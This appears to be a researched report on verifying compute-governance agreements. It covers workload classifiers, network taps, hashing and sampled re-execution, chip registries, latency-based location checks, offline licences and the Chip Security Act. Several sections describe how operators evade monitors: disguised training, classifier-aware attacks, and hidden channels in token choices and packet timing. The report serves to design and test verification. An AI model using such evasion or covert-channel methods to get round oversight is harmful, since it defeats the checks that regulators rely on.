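Sarbakysh and Moskvin's bandwidth alarm was a very simple classifier that applied fixed thresholds to network traffic. More elaborate classifiers combine several measurements and look for patterns over time. The 95% accuracy that Ansari cited came from tests with cooperative customers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested what happens when the operator tries to hide training.

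The study used nine measurements that NVIDIA chips can report every second without slowing down. Seven cover the chip's activity, memory, clock speeds, power and temperature. The other two are the amounts of data sent and received over PCIe, so none of the nine measures traffic between servers. The study shows how well telemetry in general can reveal training, but provides little evidence about network traffic.

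Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, about 117 chip-hours in total.

| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Other computing, including idle chips | 185 |

Their software divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, then classified whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time: it detected 98.9% of the training and mislabelled 3.1% of the other work as training.

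That rate of false alarms is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so an honest operator could set off about 88 alarms per chip per day. A regulator could wait for several suspicious windows in a row or require stronger evidence in each, but would then miss more real training.

### When the operator disguises the work

Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they designed disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the new examples. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. To estimate how well it would detect a new one, they left each family out of the training data in turn.

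| Disguise, new to the classifier | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Four methods for training on several chips | 99.6–100% |
| Training mixed with 2 to 20 times as much inference | 87% |
| Training that keeps the chip lightly used | 59% |
| Full training, designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | 87% |
| LoRA training, designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | 43% |

In one of the inside-knowledge attacks, the evader ran a copy of the classifier, trained only while its estimated probability of training was below 30%, and had the chip do something else the rest of the time. Attacks of this kind evaded the previous version of the classifier up to 94% of the time, so a regulator would have to keep the classifier secret and update it often.

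Disguising a training run also takes computing time. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. A developer can spread out that energy use or hide it among other work, but the run then takes longer or needs more chips.

The multi-chip results matter most for frontier training, but every test ran on a single server with at most eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of the classifier's success to patterns in NVLink traffic, but NVLink was not among their nine measurements, so the classifier could have detected those patterns only indirectly. They also did not test disguises written in low-level chip code, or inference for many users at once.

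Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that classifying a cluster's work from outside measurements would be difficult if a government was trying to evade detection. They thought it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the cluster they were monitoring.

### Measurements from outside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot falsify the chip's readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could forge them or replay old ones. They instead identified what an NVIDIA H200 was running from its physical power draw. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. The step in which training adjusts the weights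 was especially easy to recognise.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured a chip's electric current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable. The classifier was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of disguised work. It flagged at least 99.9% of time windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden by five evasion methods. When the operator alternated between training and declared inference, the classifier caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

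The classifier raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, sensors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, although one false alarm is not enough to establish the rate. The classifier also needs a reliable recording of the declared work, and Kimpson found that incomplete or corrupt recordings can undermine the method.

External sensors can also detect the extra work involved in disguising what a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a metering plug and found that some disguises made its main processor work hard. The machine then drew 180–230 watts more than the AI chip reported, compared with 68–80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) presents a method for cases in which the verifier trusts neither the server nor the chip. It infers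 how heavily a chip is in use from the time the chip takes to perform calculations and reach its memory.

Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, or identify which model was answering users. To do either, the verifier needs evidence about the content of the work.

### Recording and repeating the work

A content check could work as follows:

1. A tap copies the data that crosses a link. On optical fibre it can use a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light and needs no power or software.
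2. A processor calculates a hash of each record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives the hash, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The operator declares which model, software and settings produced the record.
4. The verifier later selects some records at random, and the operator has to supply data that match the hashes.
5. A trusted cluster repeats the calculations and compares the results.

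The hash prevents the operator from faking a record after learning which ones the verifier will check. For inference, a record might be a prompt and its answer. To check training, the verifier could repeat the steps between two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in the run.

Low-communication training is less effective at evading content checks than at evading bandwidth caps. A method such as DiLoCo can shrink an exchange enough to fit under a cap, but the update still has to pass the tap, and the operator has to explain it. To avoid this, a developer would have to hide the update in data that looks legitimate or send it by another route.

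### How many records to check

Suppose an operator has falsified a fraction f of the records and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each check finds an honest record with probability 1 − f, so

**chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ**

If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record.

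| Share of records that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Checking 300 records works about as well when there are a billion records as when there are a million. But a small share of a large cluster is still a lot of computing. If every record represents the same amount of work, 1% of the records from a cluster of 100,000 H100s represents the work of 1,000 chips, which could pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk within a year.

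The formula assumes the records are complete. Data that bypass the tap never enter the pool, so no number of checks will find them. The operator must also commit to each record before the verifier chooses which ones to check, and must be unable to predict that choice.

Each check also has to be reliable. If 1% of records are false and a check detects only half of the false records it examines, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching the fraud instead of 95%. If one in a thousand true records fails the comparison, 3,000 checks produce about three false accusations on average.

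Sampling is also unlikely to catch a falsehood confined to one segment. An operator could join records from two training runs and present them as one. If the combined record has 10,000 segments, only the one at the join is false, and checking 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends also running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

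They also discuss an operator who chooses the training data so that repeating a segment of training seems to produce weights the operator obtained in some other way. Requiring a random order for the data makes this harder. That requirement does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data as it trains, because the data do not exist in advance to be shuffled.

### Where taps fit in a verification scheme

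Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Network taps, together with repeated calculations, can help a verifier confirm that declared work happened as described and that known clusters did no undeclared work. Evaluations of the declared models, data and code would check that the declared work followed the rules, and tracking chips through the supply chain would help confirm that no hidden clusters exist.

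Taps are one of six layers in their scheme. The others are security features inside the chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole scheme.

A tap has an advantage over a feature inside the chip because engineers can design it purely for security and add it to existing clusters. But it observes the chip only from outside, so conclusions about what the chip is doing may be wrong. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent both on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. Layers that rely on people could be ready sooner.

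In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme with two main parts. Data centres would install verification hardware built for a narrow purpose, and a separate data centre inspected by both sides would run confidential checks. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites and sensitive military uses of AI, and conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

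Both schemes need mutually trusted computing infrastructure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", to repeat confidential calculations. The schemes also depend on where the taps go, because each position captures different traffic.

| Position of the tap | Approximate data rate | Traffic recorded | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | 100 Gb/s on a typical link | Prompts, answers and anything else that enters or leaves | Work whose results stay inside |
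| Between servers | 100 GB/s per tap | Gradients and activations that cross between servers | Traffic within a server |
| Between chips | Terabytes per second | Most exchanges during a calculation | Work inside a single chip |

### Designs and prototypes

The most detailed design is for a device at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that hashes all data entering or leaving. It is meant to prevent an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

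An operator could hide messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover, such as the arbitrary numbers in each packet's header or the timing of packets. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites those numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To generate the replacement numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

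The design contains no processor that both the operator and the verifier have to trust. Each owns some of the components, and passive splitters let each monitor the other's output, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the packet processing in software, at about 39 Mb/s, but have not built the hardware. A single 100 Gb/s link is more than 2,500 times faster. They cite existing network equipment that cleans packets at 100 Gb/s, and estimate that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

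*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a broader system that connects taps to an auditing environment and also does not need mutually trusted chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026) have built prototypes with physical taps, but give no data rates or results from attempts to defeat them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists taps among the supporting technologies for verification, along with power monitors and proof that a device's memory has been securely erased.

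### Results that do not repeat exactly

Repeating a calculation may give a slightly different result even when the operator is honest, because chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds each 4 separately, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

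The interconnect can affect the order in which gradients are added. A ring, a tree and a switch that does the addition itself may each add the same gradients in a different order. The calculation is easier to repeat when the order is fixed and documented than when the network changes it in response to traffic or failures, unless the operator also records those changes.

Language model outputs also vary because software often chooses each token partly at random, and because some mixture-of-experts models assign a token to experts according to what else is in the batch. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the random seeds, repeating whole batches, and using integer arithmetic, which does not have the same rounding problem. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference can already repeat exactly when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. They also note that DeepSeek has released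 software for exactly repeatable calculations, apparently with little loss of speed.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025) address the remaining differences in *DiFR*, a method for verifying inference when results vary. The verifier must tolerate small deviations, but an operator can exploit that tolerance by choosing between acceptable tokens to spell out a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues use results from Rinberg, Karvonen and others to estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape in this way. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

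**200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second**

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The rate is also about three times the average upload rate of a Covenant-72B participant, so the channel could in principle carry compressed training updates. The estimate assumes that every chip is busy with inference and that the operator controls all the answers. Even so, Cankaya and colleagues consider this channel by far the largest remaining leak in their design.

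### Fast and encrypted links

The tap has to copy the data before anyone can check it. Baker and colleagues consider this very difficult for the links between chips, which carry terabytes per second. NVLink is proprietary, and manufacturers put memory in the same package as the chip, so adding taps would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. The GB200 NVL72 also uses copper cables for its scale-up network, so a passive optical splitter would not work on it. Huawei's optical links between cabinets would be easier to split, but the tap would still have to handle the volume of data.

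Links between servers are slower and more standardised than links inside them, but the network cards of one H100 server still send 400 GB/s at full speed, or about 35 petabytes a day. A verifier would have to either store just a random sample of the data or analyse all of it as it arrived. In a multiplane network, where a message can be split across several parallel networks, the taps on all the planes would have to select pieces of the same message.

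Switches that add up gradients create a similar problem. A tap beside one chip records that chip's contribution and the final total. To check the total, the verifier also needs the contributions from all the other chips.

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing the gateway at the edge of the data centre, just after the operator decrypts incoming traffic, so that it receives the traffic unencrypted. If the traffic is still encrypted further inside, the gateway could hash the encrypted traffic and the operator could store the keys for later checks. When individual accelerators encrypt the traffic between them, as in NVIDIA's Rubin rack, it is never unencrypted on the cables. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing the keys only to chips that the operator supervises, or turning this encryption off in normal use.

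### Covering every link

If a data centre has only a few fibres to the outside, they are much easier to monitor than the thousands of links inside because they need fewer taps. But inspectors have to make sure that no traffic bypasses this gateway through the storage or management networks, or through private fibre to other sites. Cankaya and colleagues also mention radio signals, messages sent through power lines, and heat as possible hidden channels.

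The gateway cannot rule out hidden work. An operator might run a secret experiment and send out only a brief conclusion. Even the timing of faked hardware failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips, which is far too little for a model's weights but enough for a short message. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend adding taps inside the cluster or measuring how much of its computing capacity the declared work used.

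Clearly bounded pods would make such internal taps easier to place. In a large network with full bandwidth everywhere, a verifier who tapped only some links could not rule out traffic on the others.

### Protecting trade secrets

Network taps at the edge of a data centre mostly copy prompts and answers, which can include users' private information. Taps inside may also copy activations, gradients and model weights. Collecting more complete evidence therefore exposes more of the operator's secrets, and storing it for later checks creates another target for thieves.

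Hashes reduce the exposure because the operator keeps the original data until the verifier selects a record. The selected data would then go to the trusted cluster. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the operator supervises their use and controls what leaves the building. The verifier would learn whether the results matched but could not take the model.

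Results repeat most exactly if this cluster uses the same type of chip that produced them, but a verifier may not trust chips that the other side designed or manufactured. Imitating the chips in software avoids that problem, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real chips. Cankaya and colleagues suggest running identical chips behind another set of taps, so the verifier does not have to trust the chips.

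## Tracking and licensing hardware through the supply chain

Bandwidth caps and network taps work only in data centres that a verifier knows about. To find out whether there are others, a government would have to track the hardware from the factory to the building where it runs. Accelerators pass through few companies, which makes them easier to track than the switches and cables that connect them.

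### From design to data centre

NVIDIA designs its accelerators but doesn't manufacture them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, TSMC makes and packages most of them in Taiwan. Packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from other companies. The finished part may then travel to several test sites before a server maker installs it.

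| Stage | Typical companies | What they could record | What they could refuse or build in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA, AMD, Google | Features of each chip and number ordered | An identity, a meter or a licence check in the chip |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Wafers made for each customer | Work for a banned customer |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold to each customer | Sales to unapproved chip makers |
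| Packaging and testing | TSMC and specialist test companies | Identity of every working chip | Release of unregistered chips |
| Server assembly | Super Micro, Dell, Foxconn | Chips and network cards in each server | Shipment to an unapproved buyer |
| Sale | Manufacturers, distributors, resellers | Buyer, destination and later resales | Sales to buyers who fail checks |
| Data centre | Cloud companies and other owners | Location and connections of each chip | Service to unapproved customers |

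The early stages are the best place to count chips, because inspectors can compare one company's figures with another's. Suppose each accelerator needs eight memory stacks. If memory makers report selling 800,000 stacks to one designer, and the designer reports only 80,000 accelerators, inspectors should ask what happened to the other 160,000 stacks. Some may be in storage or faulty chips, but the designer could also have produced accelerators it didn't declare.

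Only a few governments would have to cooperate. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as especially important partners for the United States. If these governments agreed on a security feature, designers could build it into all the most advanced chips that depend on this supply chain.

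A chip factory cannot know whether its chips will be used to answer customers' questions or to train a frontier model. A server maker knows more, especially if it ships a complete 72-chip rack with the scale-up network already installed. Only the data-centre operator knows how the racks are connected. Factory records can therefore show how many chips exist, but not how large the clusters built from them are.

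### The supply chain for network equipment

Companies such as Broadcom, Marvell and NVIDIA design the chips for switches and network cards, a contract manufacturer produces them, and an equipment maker builds them into finished products. Optical transceivers combine lasers with a signal-processing chip. Copper cables and glass fibre are much simpler, and many more factories can make them.

Manufacturers could record their sales at each of these stages. Some of the equipment also has an identifier that an inspector could check later. A network card has a unique address, although its owner can usually make it show a different one. Transceivers normally store a serial number that the switch can read, but plain glass fibre has no electronic identifier.

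| Hardware | Suppliers | Substitutes | Ordinary uses | Production in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Few, with NVIDIA far ahead | Older or Chinese chips, usually slower | Inference, scientific computing | Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| Scale-up switches | Often one per standard | Few, once the buyer has chosen an accelerator | Almost none | Huawei has its own system |
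| Scale-out switches and network cards | Several | InfiniBand, Ethernet, or more units of slower equipment | Cloud services, storage, telecommunications | Huawei and others make Ethernet equipment |
| Optical transceivers | Many | Larger numbers of slower transceivers | Most large data centres and telephone networks | Chinese companies are among the largest makers |
| Cables | Very many | Other cables of the right type | All networks | Widespread |

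The Huawei figure of 572,000 chips comes from Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article that opposes new chip controls. The article puts the figure for the same period of 2025 at just over 300,000. The chip count overstates Huawei's position. If all 572,000 chips were as powerful as those in Huawei's Atlas 950, together they would match about 32,000 Rubin accelerators or 280,000 H100s.

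Scale-out equipment is a poor target for a sales ban. A ban would affect many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and a determined buyer could turn to another supplier or buy more of a slower product. It would also have little effect on low-communication training.

An authority that already tracked NVIDIA's accelerators would learn little more by tracking NVLink switches, because NVIDIA puts both in the same servers and racks. The switches would otherwise seem promising to track, since they have one supplier and almost no other use.

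Sales records for network equipment can provide evidence of undeclared clusters. Alibaba's network, for example, has about 360 scale-out switches for 15,000 GPUs. If fibre connected every GPU to its first switch, those links alone would need 30,000 transceivers, one at each end. A large order of fast transceivers for a building with no declared accelerators would give inspectors a reason to visit, though the building might be a storage centre. The absence of such an order would prove little, since the owner could have reused old equipment or bought it through several companies.

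### How restricted chips reach China

Smuggling often begins with a legal purchase. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to deceive inspectors, then shipped them to China. Anyone can set up a shell company in a few hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the US government's blacklist.

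C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for restricted NVIDIA chips in Chinese government records, trade data and company records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes three routes: purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and importers that hide who owns them. One importer, already under US scrutiny, had handled $4.6 billion worth of chips.

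The shipments that C4ADS traced were much smaller. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese institutions bought 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. C4ADS also traced $13.4 million worth of chips, about 440 at the same price, through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some had travelled from Taiwan to Vietnam, where test facilities gave the trip a plausible purpose.

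In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One was a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, accused of diverting NVIDIA processors (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). If the charges are true, the weak point was a company that manufacturers and regulators would expect to keep reliable records.

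Estimates of how many advanced chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. *Chip Smuggling* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, possibly a third of China's computing capacity. Counted in 16-bit operations, even the lower figure is nearly three times the number of H100s needed to reach the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. The upper figure is more than five times the lower one, which shows how little outsiders know about where the chips are.

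### A chip registry

A registry would replace such estimates with a list of chips and their owners. It could work as follows:

1. After testing a finished chip, the manufacturer gives it a unique identity and a private key that stays inside the chip.
2. The manufacturer enters the chip's identity, type and first buyer in the registry.
3. The buyer and seller both report every later sale.
4. The data-centre operator reports where the chip is and which cluster it belongs to.
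5. Inspectors visit without warning and compare a random sample of chips with the list.
6. The owner reports broken chips and returns them or proves their destruction.

Owners could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If an owner of 100,000 accelerators falsely reported 2% of them as broken each year, 2,000 working chips would leave the registry annually. The manufacturer could limit this by replacing a chip only after receiving the old one, but an owner who wanted unregistered chips might not ask for replacements.

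The Malaysian case shows why a single inspection isn't enough, since the chips were there when the inspectors came. Rehman (2026) warns in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that if audits are merely "periodic", owners who know when inspectors will arrive can move incriminating equipment beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this point concerns inspection practice and holds however a court would interpret "periodic".

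A registry supports other measures by listing which chips exist, but it doesn't itself prevent anyone from using a chip. Without a registry, a regulator who receives no location signal from a chip may not know that the chip exists. CNAS likewise considers ownership tracking and some inspections necessary to support controls built into chips.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip's location can be checked from how quickly it responds to a message, because no signal can travel faster than light. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes such a plan by Bill Foster, a US congressman and former particle physicist. It also cites two sources who say Alphabet already tracks its TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft.

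A check could have four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and stops the clock.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

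**maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond**

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and every device on the way adds delay. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

An owner can delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the test is good at confirming that a chip is near a server in a permitted country. Singapore, for example, is about 2,000 km from the island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China. If a chip replies to a Singapore server within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 km away and cannot be in Hainan.

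Border regions require more precision. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so to show that a chip there is not in China, the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about 0.3 milliseconds.

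Such a check can identify the country, but it can't distinguish two data centres in the same city or show whether the chips inside them are connected. It also can't detect a Chinese company renting the chips over the internet, because the chips never move.

The signature in step 2 stops a smuggler from using an ordinary computer near the server to answer for a chip in China. The computer would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the signature, which would make the reply too slow. Someone who extracted the private key could still make the computer imitate the chip. A radio link could also make a chip seem closer than it is, because radio signals travel about 1.5 times as fast as light in fibre. A cautious verifier would therefore treat a 10-millisecond reply as proof only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

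Many smuggled chips would never reply. A regulator could then ask a chip's registered owner for an explanation or send an inspector, but would not know where the chip had gone.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing would stop a missing chip from working indefinitely. As CNAS describes it, the chip needs a licence to operate and uses it up as it performs calculations. A protected module in the chip could manage this without an internet connection:

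1. A manufacturer or regulator signs a licence for one chip and a fixed number of operations.
2. The owner loads the licence, for example from a memory stick.
3. The module checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the licence before.
4. It counts the chip's operations and subtracts them from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

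The size of the allowance matters. For an H100, a licence for 30 days at full 16-bit speed would allow

**9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations**

A licence for 30 days of computing at full speed would last 75 days at 40% of that speed. If the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case had been H100s with new licences of this size, they could have performed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations after the theft, nearly twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. A licence for one day at full speed would cut this to a thirtieth. But with such short licences, an honest owner could lose the use of a whole data centre for a day or more if the issuer had a technical problem or a political dispute with the owner's country.

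Licences also can't easily separate training from inference. About 800 H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a year. A company that serves its users with 10,000 H100s would need an allowance more than 12 times that size for inference alone. It could secretly use part of that allowance for training, and the meter would count those operations the same way. The regulator would still need a network tap or another way to check what the chips are computing.

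Existing chips have some of the necessary parts, and some manufacturers sell licences that switch chip features on or off remotely. Protecting a chip from a skilled attacker who has it in a laboratory is much harder, and CNAS estimated in 2024 that the work would take 18 months to four years. In the meantime, CNAS suggests firmware licences for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, followed by chips that show visible signs of tampering. Inspectors would have to look for those signs, so they would still need access to the data centre.

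### When training is spread over many sites

Measures that apply to individual chips don't rely on fast links between sites. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each would need as many registry entries and licences as one site with 100,000, even if they synchronised only once an hour.

| Measure | What it can still do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Count the chips at every site and identify their owners | Unregistered chips, and which sites work together |
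| Location check | Confirm which country each chip is in | Chips that do not reply, and remote customers |
| Offline licence | Limit the total computation of each chip | Chips without the feature, and the purpose of the work |
| Records of network equipment | Help find large sites | Sites joined by ordinary internet connections |

A registry could help most if one company owned all the sites, because the regulator could add up their chips without measuring traffic between them. If ten companies each owned one site, the registry would list ten medium-sized clusters without showing any connection between them. To find a connection, investigators would have to look at payments, staff and contracts, or obtain network records from every site.

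None of these measures would cover chips that China designs and makes for itself unless China agreed to take part. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 may have provided almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's lowest estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

### The Chip Security Act and other US policy

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips outside the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. That version, as quoted by Rehman, would give the Commerce Department one year to require that exported chips have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them illegally.

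The act leaves the choice of mechanism to the department. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, statements from companies, and location signals from the chips. Location signals are much harder to fake than statements, because a smuggler with a shell company could easily sign a false statement but would need the chip's key to fake a fast signed reply. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and lets the department waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

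The Chip Security Act would have a small direct cost to the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates $12 million in spending between 2026 and 2031, which would not pay for many inspectors abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that CSET found in September 2026 that location signals were the cheapest option.

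Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the department could still choose the method. Foster plans to propose a stricter rule in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

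In 2025, NVIDIA introduced its Fleet Intelligence tracking software as a voluntary service. On 30 November 2026, it announced that non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no starting date. By the time of the announcement, the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, well below the lowest estimate of the number smuggled.

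Fleet Intelligence installs a program on each server to collect measurements from the GPUs, NVLink and the network. It also collects signed statements from the GPUs that their firmware is genuine, and NVIDIA says these checks run daily or on demand. Such records could help an auditor work out which chips belong to a cluster and where they are. But the signed statements work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, not on the H100 or H200.

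NVIDIA's technical description explains how the software groups servers by location, but not how it would detect an operator who gave a false location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delay to check location. An independent auditor would need to know which trusted servers measure the delay and whether the GPU signs the reply. A smuggler could also remove the software, since it runs on the owner's server, and the missing reports would raise suspicion only if someone was expecting reports from that chip.

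The US government has also considered basing export licences on the quantity of chips, but withdrew a draft rule in March 2026. A quantity limit has the same weakness as a limit on cluster size. Ten buyers could each stay below the limit, then connect their chips or train one model over slower links. A licence could forbid this, but someone would have to check the connections or discover that the buyers were working together.

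A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that remotely supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A data centre may also need a licence if it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who the customers are, which a location check can't reveal.

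Informants could provide that kind of information. An employee may know that several sites are training one model even when their network traffic looks ordinary. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a separate bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their reports.

### Objections from industry, China and security researchers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. Fleet Intelligence now provides better evidence that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate, but it does not yet show that tracking works against a smuggler who has the chips and wants to deceive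 the system.

NVIDIA also disputes the scale of the problem. In a statement quoted by Infobae, the company said the authorities and the media had found an "insignificant" amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already has. Individual shipments such as those C4ADS traced fit this description, but they are only the ones that left a public trail. The larger estimates rely on indirect evidence and have wide ranges, but if Epoch AI's figure of up to a third of China's capacity is even roughly right, diversion is significant.

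Tracking could delay legitimate sales. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia. He said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements under the November rule, but he was willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Companies like his might accept tracking in return for faster licences.

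A more serious commercial objection is that controls encourage foreign competitors. Townhall points to a 1998 US law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the restrictions. Buyers of AI chips might likewise choose Chinese products if American ones came with tracking and Chinese ones didn't.

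CNAS uses the same concern to argue for tracking. Because US officials can't tell where chips go after export, they restrict whole countries, including many harmless buyers. Reliable location checks could let them approve more sales. That depends on the government relaxing other restrictions in return, but the Chip Security Act has advanced together with two bills that would tighten them. China's government already discourages companies there from buying American AI chips, so NVIDIA would probably lose fewer sales to tracking in China than in countries still choosing a supplier.

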